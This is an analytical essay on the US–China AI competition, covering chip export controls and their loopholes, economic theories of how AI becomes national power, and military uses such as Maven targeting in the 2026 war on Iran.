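The comparison is even harder because the United States has tried to slow China down. During Trump's first term, his administration persuaded the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of the best AI chips and of many more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The early rules still allowed Nvidia to sell China a slightly weaker chip, the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The Biden administration banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

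Since then, policy has gone back and forth. The second Trump administration halted sales of the H20, another chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then began licensing the H200, a much stronger chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

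Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had arrived. The buyers may matter as much as the number of chips. Four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

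Smugglers have probably supplied far more chips to China than these licensed sales have. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

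Renting chips was simpler, and it was legal because the controls covered their sale but not their use over the internet. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy for Shanghai. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their best models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to end the practice, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

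In November, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so the rule can't explain much about the models that testers compared in December. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond by training models at home and using overseas data centres to run them for customers.

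Distillation is another way around the controls, because training on a stronger model's answers avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the original. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own sources of training data. Outsiders can't measure how much of any model's ability came from copying. Distillation still takes a lot of computing power. It can keep a company close behind the leader, but it is less useful for overtaking, because a company that has caught up has no better model to copy.

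Export controls make Chinese AI look weaker than it would be under free trade, while smuggling, renting and distillation make it look stronger than it would be if China relied on its own resources. Nobody knows the size of any of these effects, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the political system.

### Whether the controls work

Anthropic argues that the controls have worked well and would work better without the loopholes. Its best evidence comes from Chinese company leaders. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. These statements are fairly convincing, because a company trying to impress customers and investors has little reason to advertise a weakness. Xi also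 told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had a gap to close in basic theory and key technologies, though he did not blame the gap entirely on American controls.

The main Chinese reply is that engineers can work around the chip shortage. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that it could get good results by linking many of them together. This works where electricity is plentiful, as it is in China, though it still requires a large supply of chips. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, shows that the method can produce a competitive model. Chinese officials also say that the controls hurt American companies and make China more determined to become self-sufficient. Anthropic suspects that officials who call the controls futile mainly want to persuade Washington to drop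 them.

Some Americans agree that the controls could backfire. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chhabra answers that the Communist Party will never accept such dependence, and would buy American chips only until Chinese companies could replace them. Beijing's behaviour partly supports his view. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. China was short of chips at the time, so its government seems to value independence more than getting the best models as soon as possible.

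It is harder to say whether the controls created that desire for independence. China was already trying to replace foreign chips well before the 2022 restrictions, having launched its national chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. But Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia had little reason to help Huawei improve until they could no longer count on buying from Nvidia. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI in the short run and given Chinese chipmakers more customers. Which effect proves larger depends on how soon those chipmakers can produce good chips in large numbers, and Anthropic sees little sign of them doing this.

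If the controls account for much of the American lead, that doesn't show that democracies are better at AI. Autocracies restrict exports too, and in 2025 China used its control of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, to put pressure on the United States. A supporter of claim A could reply that Washington needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, and that democracies find it easier to cooperate with each other. But during the Cold War the United States ran a similar system to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and a common enemy was enough for the members to cooperate, even while one of them, Portugal, was a dictatorship.

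## How AI-driven science and innovation become economic power

The American lead in AI could make the United States more powerful even if nobody knows how much of that lead comes from the country's political system. The economic half of this claim, claim B, depends on a chain of events that usually takes years. AI makes research cheaper or faster, researchers find something useful, and a company turns it into a product. Other companies buy the product, then spend money on equipment, training and reorganisation to get the most out of it. Productivity rises only after these changes, when the same workers and machines produce more. A government can tax the extra output and spend the money on an army, or on loans and aid that win support from other countries.

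Any step between a scientific discovery and the sale of a product can hold up the rest. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But any drug that comes out of this work needs years of trials in patients. A Swiss company can also make and sell a medicine that began with a discovery in London, so a country that leads in discovery doesn't always gain the most from it.

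### The cost-share rule

Economists can roughly estimate how much a technology adds to an economy by multiplying the share of output it affects by the percentage it cuts from costs. If road freight makes up 2% of an economy and self-driving lorries make it 30% cheaper, the economy gains about 0.6%. This rule comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That left 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments with call centre staff and writers suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27%, or 14.4% of total costs, because companies also pay for things other than labour. The gain in productivity over ten years was then:

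0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is less than 0.07% a year, far too little to change the balance of power between countries.

Later experiments found larger savings. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation using tests on consultants, data analysts and managers, together with a projection of how much models will improve. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a 175% gain in productivity and a labour share of 57% to get an overall productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

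This new estimate is probably too high because it treats a 175% gain in productivity as a 175% cost saving. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each item by 64%, and with that figure the rule gives about 7%. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's adjustment for tasks that aren't worth automating, which would reduce the gain to about 1.7%. But the 23% he used for that adjustment came from research on computer vision, so it is a poor guide to how widely companies will use language models. The newer evidence therefore supports a gain several times larger than Acemoglu's, and how much larger depends mainly on adoption.

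The rule also gives no value to new products, such as a medicine that doesn't exist yet, because they have no share of today's output. And it treats research as just another cost. The United States spends about 3.5% of its output on research and development, so by this rule halving the cost of research would add less than 2% to output. But most later gains in productivity come from research, and cheaper research could raise growth every year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this its main criticism, and argues that even a fairly mild change in how scientists work, such as relying more on computing, could double the growth rate of productivity. After ten years of productivity growth at 2% a year instead of 1%, the economy would be about 10% larger.

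### Ding's theory of diffusion

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that the economic advantage goes to whichever country is best at spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy. He rejects leading-sector theory, which holds that a country becomes a great economic power by dominating a few new industries.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
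|---|---|---|
| When the technology matters most | Soon after its invention | Decades later, as more industries use it |
| How a country gets ahead | It invents first and keeps a near-monopoly | It adopts faster and more widely than its rivals |
| Where the gains appear | In a few fast-growing industries | Across most of the economy |
| Which skills matter most | Those of the best scientists and inventors | Those of a large number of ordinary engineers |

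Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. The first took place in Britain between about 1780 and 1840. Leading-sector theory credits Britain's rise to cotton and iron. But *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), FAI's review of Ding's book, explains that industrial output didn't begin to grow dramatically until decades after the new spinning machines appeared. Ding thinks Britain overtook France and the Netherlands because machines spread through many trades. Britain had plenty of mechanics to build and repair them, including some who learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

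Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had many of the world's best chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another. Many of them also adopted basic chemical processes, so the United States made wider use of chemistry than Germany did.

Japan is Ding's most useful case because leading-sector theory predicts the wrong result. In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and in much of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own, but it never did. Computers spread more widely in the United States, partly because the country had more software engineers, and American productivity then grew quickly in the late 1990s.

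### Criticism of the theory

The 2025 roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues) reviews Ding's book. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objects that the theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, because it is hard to know in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some warning from patents by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary.

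Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, point out that Ding never specifies which kinds of training system work. Without that, one could conclude that a country's training was good just because technology spread quickly there. Ding accepts that training systems differ, from evening lectures in Britain to American computer science degrees, but says their function was always to produce more engineers.

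David Kang of the University of Southern California has a simpler explanation. He thinks Japan failed to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people and its governments avoided economic reforms for decades. Kang puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, but it was closer to half. Japan also came closer to catching up than he suggests, with its total output reaching 71% of the American level in the early 1990s. We can't tell from Japan's case alone whether slow adoption, a smaller population or bad policy was to blame.

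Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers. In Ding's theory, adoption depends on engineers who learn a new technology and fit it into their industries. If AI agents could do much of that work, a country short of engineers could use more agents instead. The country with the best models and the most chips would then also be good at adopting AI, and the two theories would predict the same winner.

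### What it means for China and the United States

Ding expected the United States to do better than China at spreading AI. According to Drezner and colleagues, in his book he points to a persistent American advantage in software engineering and in businesses' use of digital technology. In 2025 he still thought the United States was well placed, but worried that its politicians were too concerned with stopping inventions from reaching China. He would rather they kept admitting Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

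China's AI+ policy is close to what Ding's theory recommends, because it measures success by adoption. But Victor Seow, a Harvard historian who took part in the roundtable, warns that governments can overstate how well a technology has spread. An office that installs a chatbot and rarely uses it might count as an adopter. According to Huxiu, China leads in industrial uses of AI. That counts against Ding's forecast, though it doesn't show whether the country's factories have become more productive.

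If Ding is right, America's current lead of three to seven months matters less than the speed of adoption. Suppose American companies get a new kind of AI six months before Chinese companies, but take ten years to use it fully while Chinese companies take seven. China would finish two and a half years earlier. Even if the American lead were 24 months, the top of Anthropic's target range, China would finish a year earlier. Export controls could still help the United States, because a country needs chips to run AI across its economy as well as to train it.

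China also starts from behind, with about 65% of America's output and a wider gap in productivity. Kang argues that because China has four times as many people, it can match American output with a quarter of the output per person. That is correct for total output, but Ding replies that power also depends on efficiency, because a government with a large population has to spend more on welfare and security at home before it has anything left to use abroad.

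Ding's theory doesn't clearly favour democracies or autocracies. Wei and Solingen ask whether regime type affects how well a country uses a new technology. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may use new technology better because they can respond faster when industry needs different skills. China's reliance on its provinces and cities could give it the same advantage.

### How one country could outgrow the rest of the world

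Ding's cases unfolded over decades, with people doing most of the work. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, asks what would happen if AI and robots could do all of it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he argues that the leading country might then become so much richer than all the others that it could dominate them without a war. He calls the argument speculative.

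A country today can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers, because children take about 20 years to grow up. If robots and AI could do every job, a country could spend its income on more of them, and they would produce more income to spend the same way. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning its rate would keep rising as the economy grew. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give similar reasons for thinking that growth could become about ten times faster. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none rules this out.

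Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson illustrates the alternative with a formula in which a country's growth rate depends on its own output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output, and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so with the same k, a larger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.6, close to the present ratio between the United States and China. The larger one initially grows at 2% a year and the smaller one at 1.2%. After 40 years, the larger one's output is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, and the smaller one's is 0.6 / (1 − 0.48), or about 1.15.

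| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.15 | 4.3 |
| 49 | 50 | 1.46 | 34 |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. By year 40 the larger economy is growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 2.3%. In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so shortages of energy, land or materials would have to slow its growth before then. The formula shows how a modest advantage in size could grow into a huge one, but not when that would happen or how far it would go.

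### Trade, supply chains and copying

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries, with three times its output, could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

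He thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The US share is now about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's did, the US share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

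But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to work out how to build the most advanced chipmaking machines itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could recover and then pull ahead. He thinks such a country might accept the loss if growth was fast enough to make it brief. But even an economy that doubled every year would need about 19 months to return to its previous output. An elected government might not survive that long, and an autocracy might find the loss easier to impose.

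Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries can copy the leader. A country at the frontier has to discover each new technology, while others can imitate it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States. AI can be easy to copy. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 was enough to give other companies useful clues about how to build something similar.

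Ordinary business would also spread the technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services wherever there were factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson gives the example of an American AI that shows workers in Germany how to build better robots using machines they already have. The robots and the factories that built the next generation would then be in Germany. American companies might collect much of the profit, but the German government could tax what they earned there.

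To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales, including to other democracies. Davidson thinks many Americans would object, because it would make the whole world, including the United States, poorer. He considers it more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He leaves open whether either would succeed.

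Countries might also refuse to join a bloc if they foresaw being left behind by its other members. If countries with 51% of world output could outgrow the other 49%, then slightly more than half of the bloc could later do the same to the rest. Davidson answers that a shared belief in democracy could reassure countries that this wouldn't happen to them. This gives ideology a role in claim B as well as claim C, because it might hold together a coalition that self-interest would break up. But the reassurance would be weakest for the smaller members if one country had most of the AI.

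Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would be far richer than everyone else. He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and began with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the world's current productive capital of roughly $400 trillion. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

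### Whether secrecy could stop the copying

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that Davidson overestimates how fast rivals could copy the leader. Spies steal documents and engineers take products apart at human speed. If one country's AI were making progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month delay in copying would leave its rivals' technology 50 years behind by the old standard.

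Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rarer. Thousands of people at AI companies now know valuable secrets, and any of them could change jobs or talk to a foreign agent. If AI systems did the research, hardly anyone would know the details. He thinks AI systems would also be easier to stop from leaking than people are. The leader's AI would probably also be better at keeping hackers out.

Davidson answered that other countries would have advanced AI too. If AI made invention 100 times faster, he saw no reason for it to speed up copying any less, since copiers have a finished product to study. He also thought companies such as ASML would have strong bargaining power because they could sell to whoever came second. Kokotajlo responded that AI only six months behind might still copy far too slowly, and that the leader could find ways around an uncooperative supplier.

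Davidson and Kokotajlo eventually agreed that the answer depends on how fast a country could build physical things. If the United States had a quarter of the world's factories and machines and everyone else stood still, it would have to triple its own to reach half of the world's total. To do that within a six-month lead, it would need to double them in less than four months and keep growing at that rate. Davidson doubted that this would be possible so soon. Kokotajlo thought it might be, though he described his forecasts as very uncertain. Secrets are also harder to keep while the leader is selling its AI abroad, because rivals can copy it through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs.

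### Why growth might not explode

Both men assume that AI will greatly speed up economic growth, and many people who build AI agree. Amodei has said it could bring growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Most economists expect much less because of what Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti (2026) call weak links. In their model, the economy is a set of tasks that depend on each other, so the slowest ones limit total output.

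Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and approval took until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Jones's similar argument that, in research generally, the steps that are hard to improve limit how many new ideas AI can produce.

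Jones and Tonetti estimate that companies have historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their paper suggests that AI might raise output by only 4% by 2040, and that explosive growth might not be visible until after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even this scenario assumes slow automation, and predicts growth of at least 30% by then.

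Much therefore depends on how many tasks AI can do and how much the remaining tasks limit growth. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth passes 30% a year once AI automates about 50 to 70% of tasks. Even with much stronger bottlenecks, the model usually still shows a huge acceleration within five years, a result Epoch AI itself considers too aggressive to be plausible.

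Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a standard economic model can produce an explosion. But they think it requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap.
- There are enough buyers for the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
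- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If AI made software and legal advice almost free, people would probably spend the money they saved on houses, restaurant meals and care for their parents. These goods and services would then make up a larger share of the economy, but AI might do little to increase their supply.

Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5% a year is a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years. That would still be enormous, since an economy that grows at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. It could also change the balance of power if only one country grew that fast. If the United States grew at 4.5% a year for a decade while China grew at 2%, the US economy would go from about 1.5 times the size of China's to almost twice. If both grew at 4.5%, both would be much richer, but the US economy would still be about 1.5 times the size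 of China's.

### What AI has added so far

As of late 2026, AI's most impressive results are in research. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. But a proof has no market price, and it can take a long time to become useful. Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and in 1977 three computer scientists used it to design an encryption method that later protected online shopping. Even practical results can barely register in economic statistics. When Firefox's developers used Anthropic's model to fix hundreds of security bugs, their users became safer, but the browser is free, so the repairs added almost nothing to measured output.

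The largest economic effect so far comes from building data centres. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.5% of its output. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised American output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money buys imported equipment, which adds to the output of Taiwan and other suppliers instead. Including the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%.

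These figures measure demand, and any large building project would give a country a similar boost. AI can bring lasting power only if it makes workers more productive, and the evidence that it does is weaker. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a July article on a Chinese business news site, Furman calculates that American output per hour had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He thinks AI may have added half a percentage point in total over that period. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He calculates that American companies in 2026 were producing slightly less than before with the same workers and equipment.

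Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. If Furman's half a point is right, AI has barely changed the economic balance between the United States and China. Even if China had gained nothing from AI since 2019, that would have lowered its economy only from 65% to about 64.7% of America's.

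Part of the explanation is that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues, who also find that adoption is growing fast. Furman divides companies into three groups. Most haven't really started. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little so far, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and become much more productive. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises. Furman expects the other companies to catch up, and thinks productivity growth could rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise be.

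Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. The newsletter Import AI quotes researchers who argue that the price of a given level of AI ability falls almost as fast as the amount of AI work rises. If a company did ten times as much work with AI and paid a tenth as much for each task, its spending wouldn't change. Statisticians who didn't fully adjust for the lower price would miss most of the increase. But if AI were making factories, hospitals and builders much more productive, the gains would still appear in those industries' output.

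Electricity followed a similar path. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get the main gains until the 1920s, after owners had replaced steam-driven shafts with separate electric motors and rearranged their machines. Ding's theory would predict the weak productivity figures of 2026, but the figures would also be weak if AI never added much.

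There is no sign yet of the loop Davidson describes, in which a country keeps turning extra output into more machines. According to Furman, American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1% in 2026. Spending on building factories fell by 22% in a year.

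## How an AI lead becomes military power

Armed forces can gain from AI well before the whole economy does, because they need only a few systems to work well in a few units. Economic growth also pays for weapons, but most people who worry about losing the AI race expect danger before that growth arrives. A better model could help a country's forces find flaws in software, choose targets, fly drones and design weapons, though each of these uses requires more than the model.

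### Software flaws

A better model adds to military power most directly through software. A model that finds more mistakes in code gives its owner new ways to break into enemy systems and a chance to repair its own systems first. After the release of Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun.

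Defenders benefit only if they install the repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been using for spying. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, because many organisations hadn't updated their computers.

Attackers also need more than a software flaw. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010, required detailed knowledge of the machinery and a way into a plant with no internet connection. Iran then replaced the centrifuges. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House with the RAND Corporation, 2025) that such damage is usually temporary, and that an attacker who wants a lasting result has to follow up with missiles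 or troops.

Fearon adds that if both sides have good hacking tools, neither can be sure its weapons will work, which might make leaders more reluctant to start a war. The danger is greater if only one side has them. A country that could remove every intruder from its networks while shutting down its enemy's communications would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

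### Intelligence and targeting

Armies collect far more photographs and radio signals than their analysts can study. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines radar, satellite and drone images with intercepted messages in one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests a route and a weapon. Anthropic's Claude has been used inside Maven, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls it a reasoning layer.

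Speed can also protect a country's own forces. The head of US Air Force special operations says that warning a crew in the air about a threat used to take 20 or 30 minutes, and that AI has cut this to two or three seconds.

None of this is much use without satellites, aircraft, bombs, data centres with reliable electricity and an up-to-date list of what is on the ground. AI can also be poor at recognising objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84%. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models are probably better, but they still can't recognise objects that the sensors didn't record.

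### Drones

A drone with a good model on board can keep flying after the enemy jams its radio link, and a group of drones can divide up targets among themselves. Anthropic says the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Choosing targets is harder. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, and his company still has a person make the final decision to strike.

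The number of drones a military has matters at least as much as how intelligent they are. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, many with Chinese parts. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones and most of its lithium batteries, so it could be seven months behind in AI models and still put far more drones in the air. A military also has to train crews, repair the drones and work out how to use them alongside artillery and infantry. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for this in 2024.

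Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because an attacker has to cross open ground, where better sensors can find it and more accurate weapons can hit it.

### Weapons research

Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, turning a lead in AI into a lead in many military technologies. But research is often a small part of the cost of a weapon. The Manhattan Project employed some of the world's best physicists, yet about 90% of its budget went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

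Even a familiar weapon can be hard to make in large numbers. The United States was producing about 14,000 artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by late 2025, but by the middle of that year it was making only about 40,000. The army already knew how to make the shells, but it needed new production lines, explosives and workers.

For this reason, Fearon thinks AI's biggest military effect could come from making a country's arms industry much more efficient. That would require thousands of decisions by officials, companies and officers who want different things, and he doubts that a more capable model would settle their disagreements. If robots could build and run the factories, as Davidson imagines, these disagreements would matter less.

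### Who gains from a new way of fighting

The country that invents a weapon often isn't the one that gains most from it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains why with his adoption-capacity theory. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) applies the theory to cases from battleships to suicide bombing. Adopting a new way of fighting takes money and organisational change, such as new kinds of recruits, training and tactics. How much of each is needed, and which countries can provide it, determines how fast the innovation spreads and who benefits.

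| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | Large | Few navies adopted them, and most looked for ways to sink them |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling | Small | Major powers pulled ahead, and some poorer states followed later |
| Suicide bombing | Low | Large | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the older Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

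Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but Japan later made the larger change in how it fought. For most of the two decades after 1918, Britain's air force controlled the aircraft on British carriers, and the navy got few good planes. Japan learned to use its carriers together, and in December 1941 it sent six of them to attack Pearl Harbor.

An established power can also have more to lose from a new weapon. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, this helped Germany catch up because it had no comparable old fleet to replace.

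The theory predicts that militaries will adopt some uses of AI faster than others. Adding a new model to an existing targeting system requires little change from the soldiers who use it, so a rival with a similar system could quickly do the same. Replacing fighter pilots with drones requires much more change, and an air force run by former fighter pilots may resist it. Neither money nor organisational capacity is a matter of ideology, although a political system might affect both. By this theory, a democracy with a better model could lose its advantage to an autocracy if its own air force resisted drones, and the reverse could also happen.

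### How long a lead lasts on the battlefield

A simple formula shows how adoption changes the value of a lead. Suppose the leader gets a new model today, and its rival gets an equally good one some months later. Each then needs time to turn the model into something its forces can use, which is its fielding time. The number of months in which only the leader has the new capability is:

exclusive use = lead + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

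These examples are illustrative, with all figures in months:

| Lead | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 12 | −5 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

In the first row, the rival is ready in month 19 and the leader in month 24, so the rival alone has the capability for five months. In the third row, a lead of only three months grows to seven because the rival's army is slow. The last row shows why someone who expects the Pentagon to be slow might want a lead as long as the one Anthropic proposes.

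Anthropic applies its estimate of "weeks, not years" to targeting, hacking and swarm coordination. Under the formula, the leader would keep its full seven months if both sides took equally long to field the technology, whether that was two weeks or two years. Fast fielding limits how much of the lead a slow army can lose. A leader that needs only two months keeps at least five of its seven, even if the rival fields its own version as soon as it has one.

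The claim is plausible for finding software flaws, where the model performs most of the task, and for upgrading a model inside a system that soldiers already use. Building such a system takes much longer. Defense One (2026) traces Maven to a Pentagon project in which Google worked on software to analyse drone video until it withdrew in 2018 and Palantir took over. The project began in 2017, nearly nine years before the United States used the system in Iran.

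Even replacing one model with another can be slow. Hours before the war began, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson (2026) writes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that replacing Claude would take months because it was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems. For drones, "weeks" could only mean new software for machines the army already has.

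The formula also doesn't account for ways a rival could shorten the advantage, such as stealing the design, finding a defence or managing well enough with an older model. Seven months of exclusive use is also worth little to a government that has no war to fight and no threat it is willing to carry out.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in the largest test of AI in targeting so far. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by the end of the 38th day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds.

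It is hard to know how much of this depended on AI, because the United States already had far better aircraft and missiles than Iran and there is no comparable campaign without Maven. The war also provides little evidence about the military value of an AI lead of a few months. Iran was decades behind in many kinds of weapon, while China has modern air defences, missiles that can reach American bases and its own AI models.

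Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces almost nine months after the war began, along with the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted.

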